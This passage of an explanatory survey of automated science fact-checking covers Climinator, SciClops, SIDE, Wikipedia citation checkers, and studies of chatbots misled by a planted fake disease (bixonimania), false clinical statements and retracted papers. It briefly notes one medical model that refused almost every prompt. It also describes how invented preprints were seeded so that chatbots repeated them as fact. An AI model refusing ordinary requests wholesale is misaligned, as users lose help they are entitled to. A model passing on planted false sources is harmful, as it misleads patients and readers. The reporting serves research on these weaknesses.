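All the test claims came from websites that had already published fact-checks of them. GPT-4's training data may have included those pages, in which case the test partly measured recall of the fact-checks. Such recall could explain GPT-4's high score without any documents, but so could extensive training on other climate material.

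*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' prior knowledge matters in general fact-checking. The study asked six models to write fact-checking articles from memory, then compared the evidence in them with the evidence in the real articles. A close match meant that the model might not need to search. Prior knowledge raised scores by up to 11 points out of 100.

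Using newer claims only partly solves the problem. He and colleagues collected 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. Depending on the model and the measure, 17% to 29% of them still showed a close match. Many could be checked with facts that were public before the models' training ended.

The drop in accuracy can be large on new claims. In *RealFactBench* (2025), the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on later ones, though the later claims may also have been harder.

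Leippold and colleagues do not discuss this objection in the preprint. Their design partly answers it, because the advocates cite documents an editor can open. But the instructions are contradictory, telling the advocates to use their "in-house knowledge" in one place and only the documents in another. Knowledge from training is useful for checking old myths that keep coming back, but the tests are a poor guide to how Climinator would handle a claim about a study published last week.

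### Who counts as an authority

Climinator's sources also go out of date. Its abstracts run only to 2022, and even an official source can later change its position. Leippold and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions prioritize the newest papers and draw on more journals. In a blog post about the published system, *Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate*, the team proposes continuously scanning authoritative databases for new findings.

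Even if the databases are kept up to date, someone still has to decide which ones are authoritative. In the main tests, the mediator's instructions described every document as trustworthy and ranked the IPCC, the WMO and the 1,000 scientists above the general collection of abstracts. A new finding by a little-known researcher would therefore start at a disadvantage.

There is a good case for ranking sources to some degree, because IPCC reports already weigh a large body of research, and treating a denial group's reports as their equal would create false balance. It is partly reassuring that accuracy in the denial experiment stayed high after the team removed the ranking from the instructions.

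The arrangement is least convincing when a claim is about the authority itself. Climinator rated "IPCC were wrong about Himalayan glaciers" as "incorrect", but the IPCC acknowledged in 2010 that its 2007 report had greatly exaggerated how soon the glaciers could disappear. People misleadingly use that mistake to dismiss climate science as a whole. The test counted Climinator's verdict as right because GPT-4 had labelled the claim "inaccurate".

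### Claims that research papers cannot settle

Some climate claims are hard to check against research papers however good the system is. Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues (2026), in *ClimateCheck 2026*, report on a contest in which teams matched social media claims with abstracts and gave a verdict on each pair. The organisers also sorted the misleading claims into five groups:

1. Global warming is not happening.
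2. Human greenhouse gases are not the cause.
3. The effects are harmless or even good.
4. Solutions will not work.
5. Climate science or the climate movement is unreliable.

Two systems took part in both the checking and the sorting, so the organisers could compare their results across groups. Both found relevant abstracts about equally well for every group. But they were best at recognising refuting evidence for claims that the effects of climate change are harmless, and worst for claims about solutions and the reliability of science. The test set had only six claims of the first of these two kinds and eleven of the second, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

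The organisers' explanation doesn't depend on those small numbers. Claims about solutions often concern economics or, like the dispute over breast cancer screening, values. Claims in the last group are attacks on science itself, and someone who believes climate scientists are dishonest will not accept a paper by them as proof of their honesty.

Claims about motives or conduct may still be checkable with other evidence, such as emails, funding records or the findings of an official inquiry, but Climinator has none of these. It rated "Climate scientists are in it for the money" as "unsupported", which counted as correct. That verdict is reasonable, but reports about the climate would hardly contain evidence for the accusation even if it were true. Climinator abstained on only one Skeptical Science claim, that the "Climategate" emails, which hackers took from a British climate research unit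 in 2009, suggest a conspiracy. Abstaining was the better answer given its sources.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a checker should first identify the kind of claim and then choose how to check it. It could compare factual claims with papers, and look for other evidence or ask a person about the rest. None of the teams in the contest tried this, and the sorting step would also make mistakes. On average, their systems put about 16% of claims in entirely the wrong group, and the most common wrong answer was that a claim contained no disinformation.

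## SciClops and SIDE: tools for fact-checkers and Wikipedia editors

Climinator gives a verdict, but SciClops and SIDE collect material and leave the decision to a person. SciClops gathers research papers and earlier fact-checks for someone judging a health claim in the news. SIDE looks for weak citations in Wikipedia and suggests replacements to the site's volunteer editors.

### How SciClops prepares a claim for checking

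Smeros, Castillo and Aberer (2021) report that news organisations distrust fully automated checking because its evidence is hard to interpret and one wrong verdict can ruin an outlet's reputation. The team therefore designed their tool, SciClops, to assist people, and ran it on roughly four months of health coverage, comprising about 50,000 social media posts, 12,000 news articles and 24,000 scientific papers.

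**Extracting claims.** A language model picks out sentences that contain a scientific claim, such as "Ibuprofen can worsen COVID-19 symptoms". Even people find this hard. Three crowd workers labelled each of 700 sentences, and all three saw a claim in only 82 of them. On the sentences where the workers were unanimous, 83% of the best model's picks were claims, but it found only 52% of the claims, so an editor relying on it would miss the rest.

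SciClops then clusters claims and papers by subject, using their wording and also hyperlinks, because an article often links to the study it reports. Using wording alone gave coherent clusters but often separated a claim from the paper behind it. Using links alone kept these pairs together, but the clusters made little sense. Giving both equal weight came close to wording alone on coherence and to links alone on keeping pairs together.

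**Choosing what to check first.** SciClops turns each claim into a pair of terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and gives the pair a weight:

weight = 0.4 × popularity + 0.6 × (1 − reputation)

Popularity comes from likes and reposts, and reputation from a published rating of news outlets, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The system combines the two into a weight and uses it to rank the claims in each cluster, so widely shared claims from unreliable outlets tend to come first. A claim with a popularity of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.84 if the outlet's reputation is 0.2, but only 0.42 if the reputation is 0.9. The formula could therefore lower the ranking of a misleading headline in a respected newspaper, like the one in The Washington Post about vaccinated people and COVID deaths.

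Finally, SciClops adds context by showing the person the source article, along with up to three related articles, three papers and three similar claims that fact-checkers have already judged.

### Whether the extra material helped

The main experiment used the 40 claims that SciClops ranked highest, on subjects such as medical cannabis, alcohol in pregnancy and vaccines. Non-expert crowd workers rated each claim on a scale from "highly invalid" to "highly valid". One group saw only the claim, another also saw the source article, and a third saw all the material. Smeros and colleagues do not give the group sizes, but they say the setup matched the sentence-labelling test, which involved 57 workers.

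Two experts, a microbiologist and a paediatrician, also rated the claims, and the team treated their average as the right answer. The table shows how far the other ratings typically were from that average, measured in steps on the rating scale, with large errors counting more heavily.

| Who or what rated the claims | Typical error | Average working time |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, claim only | 1.91 | 191 seconds |
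| Non-experts, claim and source article | 1.73 | 388 seconds |
| Non-experts, all the material | 1.54 | 898 seconds |
| ClaimBuster | 1.74 | not applicable |
| Google Fact Check Explorer | 2.79 | not applicable |

The full material reduced the error by 19%, and people who saw it were more confident. But they took 15 minutes instead of three, and some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the claim. The experts did not use SciClops, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helps professionals. The experts' ratings also differed from each other by 1.02 steps, even though they could see and revise each other's ratings.

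Of the two commercial systems, Google's tool searches published fact-checks, which covered only 20% of the claims, so its score mainly reflects missing answers. The other, ClaimBuster, was first built for political debates and did about as well as people who had read the source article. The group with all the material did better than ClaimBuster, but with only 40 claims the difference could be due to chance.

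Two of the claims contradicted each other. CNN had reported that marijuana does not treat post-traumatic stress disorder, while Men's Journal had said it can help. People who saw only the source articles rated both claims "valid". People who saw all the material rated the Men's Journal claim "highly invalid", as the experts did, because SciClops had found a paper whose title linked marijuana use to worse symptoms in these patients. That link doesn't prove the treatment fails, since people with worse symptoms may use more marijuana. A crowd worker who read only the title might miss this problem, which a careful editor would notice.

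### How SIDE looks for a better citation

Wikipedia requires a source for any statement that people are likely to challenge. A citation can fail to support a statement even when the statement is true, for example if it links to a newspaper's home page instead of the article. A team mostly from Meta built SIDE to find such citations. Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, and Nature Machine Intelligence published the study in 2023.

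SIDE works in four steps:

1. It reads the text before the citation, along with the titles of the section and the article.
2. It runs two searches on a 2019 copy of 134 million web pages. In one, a model writes a query and the search matches words, while the other matches meaning. Each returns 100 passages.
3. A second model scores how well each passage supports the statement. It also scores the existing source, using that source's best passage.
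4. If another page scores higher than the existing source, SIDE suggests it.

The team trained the scoring model on Wikipedia's own citations, rewarding it when it ranked the editors' chosen source higher than other pages from the search. Some of the chosen sources were poor, but the method worked well enough on average. The model ranks citations rather than labeling them good or bad, so an editor can start with the weakest.

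To test the ranking, the team mixed citations that editors had marked as failing with citations from featured articles, which editors chose as Wikipedia's best. At a strict setting, about 90% of the citations that SIDE flagged were failing, but it caught only 15% of all failing citations. The share of correct flags would be lower on Wikipedia as a whole if failing citations are rarer there than in the test.

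SIDE also assumes that the statement is true and looks only for support. If the statement is false, SIDE may find a page that repeats the error, making the statement look better sourced. Petroni and colleagues suggest using failed searches to warn editors about unverifiable statements. SIDE is also limited for scientific claims because it handles only web pages in English, while Wikipedia also cites books and journal articles.

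### How often people preferred SIDE's suggestions

The largest test covered 2,016 statements for which SIDE scored its own suggestion above the existing source. For each statement, five crowd workers compared the two sources without knowing which was which. They preferred SIDE's suggestion more than 60% of the time overall, and 70% of the time for the 10% of citations that SIDE rated weakest.

However, the workers often disagreed, scoring 0.2 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They saw only one passage from each source, which SIDE had selected. The team later examined more closely 136 existing citations in which workers had found no evidence. About 41% had none, but 30% fully supported the statement, often through several passages read together. An editor who deleted every citation that looked unsupported would therefore remove many good ones.

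The team also asked Wikipedia users to choose between a statement's existing citation and SIDE's suggestion when the existing citation had a low score. The preprint reports 106 answers from 43 users, who could read the full sources. Scientific American's *A More Reliable Wikipedia Could Come from AI Research Assistants* (2023) reports the published study's results as 21% for SIDE's suggestion, 10% for the existing citation and 39% with no preference.

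The label "no preference" may be misleading. Aleksandra Urman, a communication scientist at the University of Zurich, told the magazine that these users preferred neither source and would still have to search for one. The preprint supports her reading by describing the third option as choosing neither citation. SIDE therefore seems better at finding weak citations than at replacing them.

### Checking Wikipedia with newer models

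LLMs can now read a cited page and explain whether it supports a statement. *AI Source Verification* (Alaexis, 2026) describes a tool for this, offered by a Wikipedia editor. The user clicks on a citation, and an LLM classifies the source as supporting, partially supporting or not supporting the claim. The tool detects about 70% of bad citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones.

Alaexis found a real problem in roughly one of every 20 to 50 citations checked. If 50 of 1,000 citations are bad, the tool flags 35 of them and up to 142 good ones, so as few as one in five flags may be right. If 20 are bad, as few as 9% of flags may be right. The user page carries a warning that most flags will be false alarms.

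The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is exploring automatic checks of this kind. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* (2026), a discussion on the foundation's software-planning site, describes a trial that began with 300 edits from December 2025. The software could not check almost half of the citations, because some had no web address and many sites blocked it or required payment. Edits with checkable citations would still number about 40,000 a month on English Wikipedia, or roughly one a minute.

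Checking only that a source exists would miss much of the problem. The education charity Wiki Education examined 178 articles that software had flagged as AI-written. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that more than two thirds contained a plausible sentence citing a real and relevant source that did not contain the information. Staff probably spent far longer cleaning up these articles than their authors spent creating them.

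LLMs can also search for errors directly. For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT 5 to find an error in each day's featured article for a month. ChatGPT found at least one error he considered valid in 28 of 31 articles, and he corrected 35 errors himself. The 90% in the title is the share of articles with such an error, not the share of ChatGPT's objections that were right.

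*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a tool that searches for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of the flags, or about half.

Eight experienced editors also tried CLAIRE. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with other tools of their choice, including search engines and chatbots. The gain may be smaller in everyday editing, because the team picked articles it knew contained several contradictions. CLAIRE also doesn't determine which of two conflicting statements is wrong, so an editor has to consult the original sources.

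### Tools for professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers are dealing with more and more AI-generated material. The British charity Full Fact reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks.

Science Feedback uses AI alongside expert investigations to analyse and measure online disinformation. Its 2026 survey of social media gives a rough idea of how much work people still have to do after a keyword filter, since even on TikTok three quarters of the sampled posts were not misleading.

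Other tools let users choose which posts to check. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool added to a browser plug-in that has more than 140,000 users. Users submit a link, picture or video, and the tool shows signs of how credible the content is, including how likely it is to be AI-generated.

An AI agent, which plans and carries out a task itself, can do much more of the work. Mike Caulfield has been building automated fact-checkers for eight years. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (November 2026), he describes leaving his latest agent to check 82 photos from X overnight.

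One post claimed to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also spotted Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox version did not come out until June 2005. Caulfield says even an experienced fact-checker would struggle to find that detail.

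Caulfield read all 82 checks and calls them brilliant, but he doesn't say how many contained errors. His examples, mostly about celebrities, show what the agent can do but not how reliable it is. In one medical example, a post claimed that President Kennedy's back brace caused his death, and the check cites a medical review that describes the brace's role as disputed. The agent could not read SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-made images, so Caulfield added that test by hand for a few photos.

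### Whether manual fact-checking is over

Caulfield predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. He expects the profession to thrive and says people must still validate the agent's results.

Cameron Martel, a misinformation researcher at Johns Hopkins University, says in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) that AI is useful against myths that people have often debunked, but has failed during breaking news. He suggests that AI systems refer breaking news and other difficult claims to human fact-checkers.

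Martel's explanation is that LLMs have no stored information about current events. Searching the web partly solves this, and Caulfield's agent debunked the Bieber photo within about a day of its posting. But the facts that settled that case were years old, whereas on the first day of a disease outbreak there may be no reliable record to find.

The two views differ mainly over how much people need to do, and less over whether they should stay involved. Validating 82 checks would take almost seven hours at five minutes each, and more than 20 hours at the 15 minutes that SciClops users needed. Reviewing a finished check with links should be faster than judging a claim from a set of papers, but a supervisor who only skims the results would miss the agent's mistakes.

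### What machines do well and what editors still decide

Finding repeats is a good task for a machine. Many of the 82 photos were old fakes or variations on them, and Caulfield notes that a person can work for an hour on a check before discovering that someone has already done it. Finding repeats may save less time in science, because only one in five of the claims in the SciClops experiment had a published fact-check, although that was in 2021.

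Machines are also good at locating possible sources, as the Xbox release date shows. Deciding how much support is enough is much harder. An example from the Wikimedia trial is a sentence saying that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it joined A&M Records in 1989. A source might confirm the signing but omit the date or the fact that A&M is a major label. Many editors would probably accept such a source and look elsewhere for the rest, while a model that checks every detail could reject it.

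In a small test from the same trial, an LLM marked down one source partly because it did not confirm that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American. Such strictness could produce many flags that editors consider trivial. In science, however, the missing detail may be the dose or the group of patients, which can change the meaning of a claim, so editors have to know which details matter.

Editors also apply rules that a model may get wrong. Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, proposed using ChatGPT to give feedback on draft articles. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal*, editors rejected the idea after ChatGPT misidentified Wikipedia's policies, suggested nonexistent sources and recommended press releases, which the policies prohibit.

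The Wikimedia team is also considering whether to show its results to newcomers as they add a citation, or only to experienced editors who review recent changes. Alerting newcomers as they write could prevent errors, but Alaexis warned in the team's discussion that false alarms could discourage them. Alaexis suggested that a bot could instead tag doubtful citations or report them on the article's discussion page.

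## Bixonimania: when the evidence itself is false

SIDE, SciClops and Climinator all depend on the documents they search. If a document is fraudulent, a checker can read it accurately and still mislead the user. In 2024 a Swedish research team used an eye condition it had invented to show how readily chatbots repeat claims from such documents.

### The invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, was teaching students about LLMs and wanted a clear example of how information from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. Her team made up bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and darkens the skin around them. In early 2024 the team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. The preprints appeared on 26 April and 6 May.

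Both preprints contained clear signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, and at least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The authors' university does not exist, and they thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. In the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), the "blue light" has a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red.

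Chatbots were already describing the disease as real in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described only symptoms, chatbots always suggested other conditions first, such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

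Some of these answers may have drawn on the blog posts alone, because the first preprint did not go up until late April. How soon the answers appeared also suggests that the chatbots found the material through live web searches, since companies usually finish training a model months before they release it. If so, cleaning up training data would not have prevented the problem.

People made the same mistake. A paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made chatbots more likely to present the disease as real, although she gives no before-and-after figures. Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, and Nature reported on the experiment on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania*, which had been online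 for 23 months, for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

Several chatbots gave corrected answers after Nature's report. That is weak evidence that they had become better at spotting fakes, because a search for "bixonimania" now brings up articles about the hoax. The experiment followed a single disease, so it didn't measure how often chatbots are misled by false papers.

Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, asks whether it was ethical to leave the preprints online. Chatbots repeated the claim within weeks, so the team had its main result by mid-2024, but the preprints stayed up for almost two more years. During that time a chatbot could have given someone with a real eyelid problem a false explanation for it. Someone who saw only that answer would have missed the jokes that protected anyone who opened the papers. Osmanovic Thunström acknowledges that malicious actors could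 also copy the method, and says the team consulted physicians and patients to minimize harm.

### Why a correct reading gives a wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a checker about the claim "Bixonimania is a skin condition that darkens the area around the eyes." The abstract of the second preprint describes it as a recently identified skin condition with that feature. A model that compares the claim with the abstract should answer "supported", which would count as correct on a test such as SciFact. An instruction to use only the supplied evidence would also keep the model from using its general medical knowledge, for example that doctors use names ending in "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

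Access to the full text might not have helped. The admission that the paper was made up was in the methods section, but DeepSciVerify, for example, would have accepted the abstract as support without opening the full paper.

A wider search would have found the second preprint and, later, the Cureus paper, both of which agreed with the first preprint. It would have found no study refuting the disease, because researchers don't run trials to disprove a condition they haven't heard of. A system like ProClaim, which rewards consistent evidence, might have stopped searching at that point.

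Anyone who read past the preprint's abstract could have seen the problem within a minute or so. A checker that links to its sources therefore gives an editor a good chance of catching a fake this crude, if the editor follows the link. The researchers who cited the preprint in the Cureus paper apparently had not read it.

### False statements in clinical language

A larger experiment measured how often models accept false medical statements. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published it in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. They sent 3.4 million prompts to 20 LLMs, according to The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*, a commentary on the study. The false statements came from three kinds of text:

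- real hospital discharge notes, into which physicians had inserted one false recommendation each
- 140 health myths from online forums such as Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written

The basic prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes one altered note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models accepted this advice.

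Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted about 32% of the false statements overall. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for forum posts, according to Dennstädt in *Medical False Statements*. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

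The gap between notes and posts doesn't fully establish that, because the two sets contained different claims. The forum myths were already in circulation, so the models' training data probably included debunkings of them. The errors in the discharge notes were new, because the physicians made them up for the study.

Another part of the experiment kept the claim the same and changed the argument around it, which makes it more informative. Adding that many people supported a statement made models almost 20 percentage points less likely to accept it. Adding that a senior clinician had confirmed it made them more likely to accept it in the discharge notes and clinical scenarios, but made little difference for the forum myths. Perhaps appeals to authority affect a model most when the claim is new to it, which would make it especially vulnerable to a new fake paper.

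GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while the worst model accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with over 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. Models trained specially for medicine did worse than general ones. One medical model accepted no false statements, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best current models may well do better, but a small model that a hospital or newsroom runs on its own computers could still have this weakness.

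### Retracted papers in AI answers

No public warning about bixonimania existed until 2026. By contrast, when a journal retracts (formally withdraws) a paper, usually over serious errors or misconduct, it publishes a notice that a checker only has to find and pass on.

In 2025, Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and colleagues took 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns, and asked ChatGPT (4o-mini, according to Horizons magazine) to assess the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a formal concern, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, and most of the papers received high scores.

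The model might have been able to identify the retracted papers even though it didn't mention the retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this ability directly in three models without web access. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 papers, all retracted well before the models' training ended, and asked about their retraction status. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

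The models called a valid paper retracted only 28 times in about 48,800 answers based on titles and abstracts. But retractions are also rare. If 20 of 10,000 papers are retracted, models with these error rates would identify about three of them and wrongly flag about six valid papers as retracted, so two out of three warnings would be false. The models' explanations were also unreliable. For one valid mathematics paper, a model invented a detailed retraction notice alleging plagiarism.

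Chatbots with web access can look up a paper's status. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then whether the journal had retracted it and why. The table shows how many papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and how many it cited without a warning in answer to the first two.

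| Tool | All five answers right (of 15) | Cited without warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools are made for research, and none of them got all five answers right for any paper. The marking was strict, since calling a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong if the tool did not say that it was retracted. Copilot did best in the second column but failed a later question for at least nine papers. A clean overview therefore does not show that a tool knows about a retraction, because the tool may not have found the paper.

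Asking a chatbot to screen a list of references is no safer. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots had to find the retracted papers among 132 publications. The chatbots were unreliable, and the same prompt could produce different answers.

The problem persisted in October 2026. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant study and called it peer-reviewed, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. They also asked for a trustworthy article on how the protein TIGIT regulates the immune response. ChatGPT offered a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation", although the journal had retracted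 it in July 2024 for falsified data.

These two examples show that a user can ask explicitly for trustworthy research and still get a retracted paper, even nine years after the retraction, but they are too few to show how common the error is. Scientists also mistakenly cite retracted papers. Of the 529 citations of the TIGIT paper, 60 came after the retraction, and some of those later papers may now serve as evidence for the same finding.

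### When an official source changes its position

Ranking official sources above individual papers would have protected a checker from bixonimania, but official sources can change too. On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised its web page on vaccines and autism, which had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The new text called that statement not evidence-based, on the grounds that studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told The New York Times that he had ordered the change.

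The CDC presented no new study that established a link, and the existing research is decisively against one. The new wording relied on a standard of proof that research can't meet, because a study can show that any effect is too small to detect but can't rule out every possible effect.

A checker that ranked the CDC highest could have changed its verdict on "vaccines cause autism" from "refuted" to "not enough evidence" overnight. Climinator's ranking of sources has the same weakness. Preferring the newest version of a page would have made this error more likely, while preferring an older one would have avoided it but left the checker wrong about how COVID-19 spreads after health agencies changed their advice for good reason. Software would have to compare the evidence behind both versions, which is much harder than comparing their dates.

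The page's layout could also mislead a checker. The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a note explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. A checker that retrieved only the heading would correctly report that it refuted the claim of a link, while one that retrieved the text below would correctly report that the text left the question open.

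### What source checks can catch

The simplest remedy is to check every paper against a database of retractions. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review asked several research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without warning that the papers had been retracted. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in a later test it cited only 5.

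Retraction data don't help until a journal or preprint server acts, which took nine years for the TIGIT paper. They also don't flag government web pages, or later papers that rely on a retracted finding. And a model may repeat a finding it learned in training without retrieving the paper, so there would be no paper to look up.

A checker can also give less weight to weak sources. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025), a study of how to detect biomedical papers that should be retracted, includes a prompt that tells a model to consider the reputation of the journal and the authors, and any problems in the title or abstract. A model following this prompt would probably have given little weight to the bixonimania preprints because of their nonexistent university and joke title. It would have had fewer grounds for marking down the TIGIT paper, which appeared in the respected *Journal of Clinical Investigation*.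 It might also mark down work by honest researchers at little-known universities. Checking reputation would not have helped with the CDC page, since the CDC's reputation was the reason to trust it.

Judging the research itself is better in principle, but the models that Thelwall tested could not do it. In a follow-up, he prompted them to check whether papers contained clear errors in their methods. They flagged between 58% and almost 100% of papers, depending on the model and the journal, which is too many for the warnings to be much use to an editor. He found plausible errors in only two of the 30 papers he checked by hand.

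The third remedy is to require several independent sources. A checker has to count sources by their origin, because the blog posts, the preprints and the Cureus citation all led back to one team. Comparing the CDC page with those of health agencies in other countries and with large reviews of the research would have exposed the conflict. This remedy seems the most useful of the three because it doesn't depend on anyone having already found the fault.

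Independent papers can still be wrong in the same direction. Journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so a search may return five studies that found an effect and miss the unpublished ones that did not. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) estimates the size of this distortion as the share of hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share of findings that hold up when other researchers repeat the study. In psychology, if the first share is about 92% and the second is 36%, the gap is 56 percentage points. The figure is rough, partly because a failed repeat does not prove the original wrong.

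Requiring several sources also holds back true findings that are new. The first report of a real disease may come from one team, in a preprint that nobody has yet confirmed, just as the bixonimania papers did. A checker could instead report that one team has described the condition in papers without peer review and that no one else has confirmed it. That answer would have been accurate for bixonimania in May 2024 and given an editor a reason to open the preprint.

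## Corrections of science misinformation: what the pooled experiments show

A checker can give the right verdict without changing what the reader believes. Most research on how people respond to corrections has tested corrections written by people, and its results are the baseline for judging those written by AI.

Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín of the University of Pennsylvania published the best-known summary of research on correcting science misinformation in 2023, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 74 studies with about 60,000 participants. Some experiments measured a false belief that people already held, while others first presented a false claim about science as true. The experimenters then corrected the claim and compared participants' ratings of it.

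The pooled data don't support Chan's statement that people "believe in the misinformation as much before as after the debunk". She made it when summing up the result in an Annenberg Public Policy Center press release, *Research Identifies Factors That Make Correcting Misinformation About Science More Successful*.

### Why the average came out near zero

The experiments measured two different things:

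- **The correction effect** compares people who saw a false claim and its correction with people who saw only the false claim. It measures what the correction achieved.
- **The persistence effect** compares people who saw both with people who saw neither. It measures how much influence the false claim still has after the correction.

Chan and Albarracín counted the first as positive and the second as negative, then combined them into a single "debunking effect". Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to judging a diet. Someone who hoped to lose 10 pounds and lost 5 is 5 pounds lighter and 5 pounds short of the goal. Nobody would average +5 and −5 and conclude that the diet did nothing.

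The table shows the figures that Chan and Albarracín sent Simmons after fixing errors in their calculations. In the first published version, the combined effect was 0.19.

| What the experiments measured | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correction effect | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Persistence effect, counted as negative | −0.34 | −0.55 to −0.12 |
| Both combined | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |

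The combined effect is not statistically significant, because its interval includes zero, but the other two effects are. Corrections therefore reduced belief in false claims about science but didn't remove it.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same criticism in Nature Human Behaviour, which had also published the meta-analysis. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the combined figure because they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a false belief, and because only 28% of the experiments had measured both the effect of the correction and the persistence of the belief. They also found signs that the correction studies were missing weak results. The persistence studies seemed to be missing cases in which little of the false belief remained, and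 the combined results looked less lopsided than either set.

The missing results are a good reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high. But combining two sets of studies with opposite gaps only hides the gaps. The result also depends on how many experiments of each kind happen to exist. In a re-analysis with a slightly different method, Simmons found that the combined figure would fall to about 0.06 if the two kinds were equally common. *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* (Hu, Lu and Yang, 2025) reproduced the original result from the same data, but the effect became significant with other methods.

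Other researchers have repeated the pessimistic reading. By Butler and colleagues' count, 18 of 52 papers cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation. Chan and Albarracín put the number at six. They also say they never suggested that corrections had no effect, but that is hard to reconcile with the press release. An automated checker that read only the abstract could make the same mistake, because the abstract reported the combined effect.

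### What an effect of 0.39 means

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 points. A correction effect of 0.39 is then about 10 points, and a persistence effect of 0.34 is about 8.

If people who never saw the claim rate it at 40, those who saw it with a correction would rate it at about 48, and those who saw it without one at about 58. In this example, the correction undoes slightly more than half the increase. The real proportion is uncertain because most experiments measured only one of the two effects.

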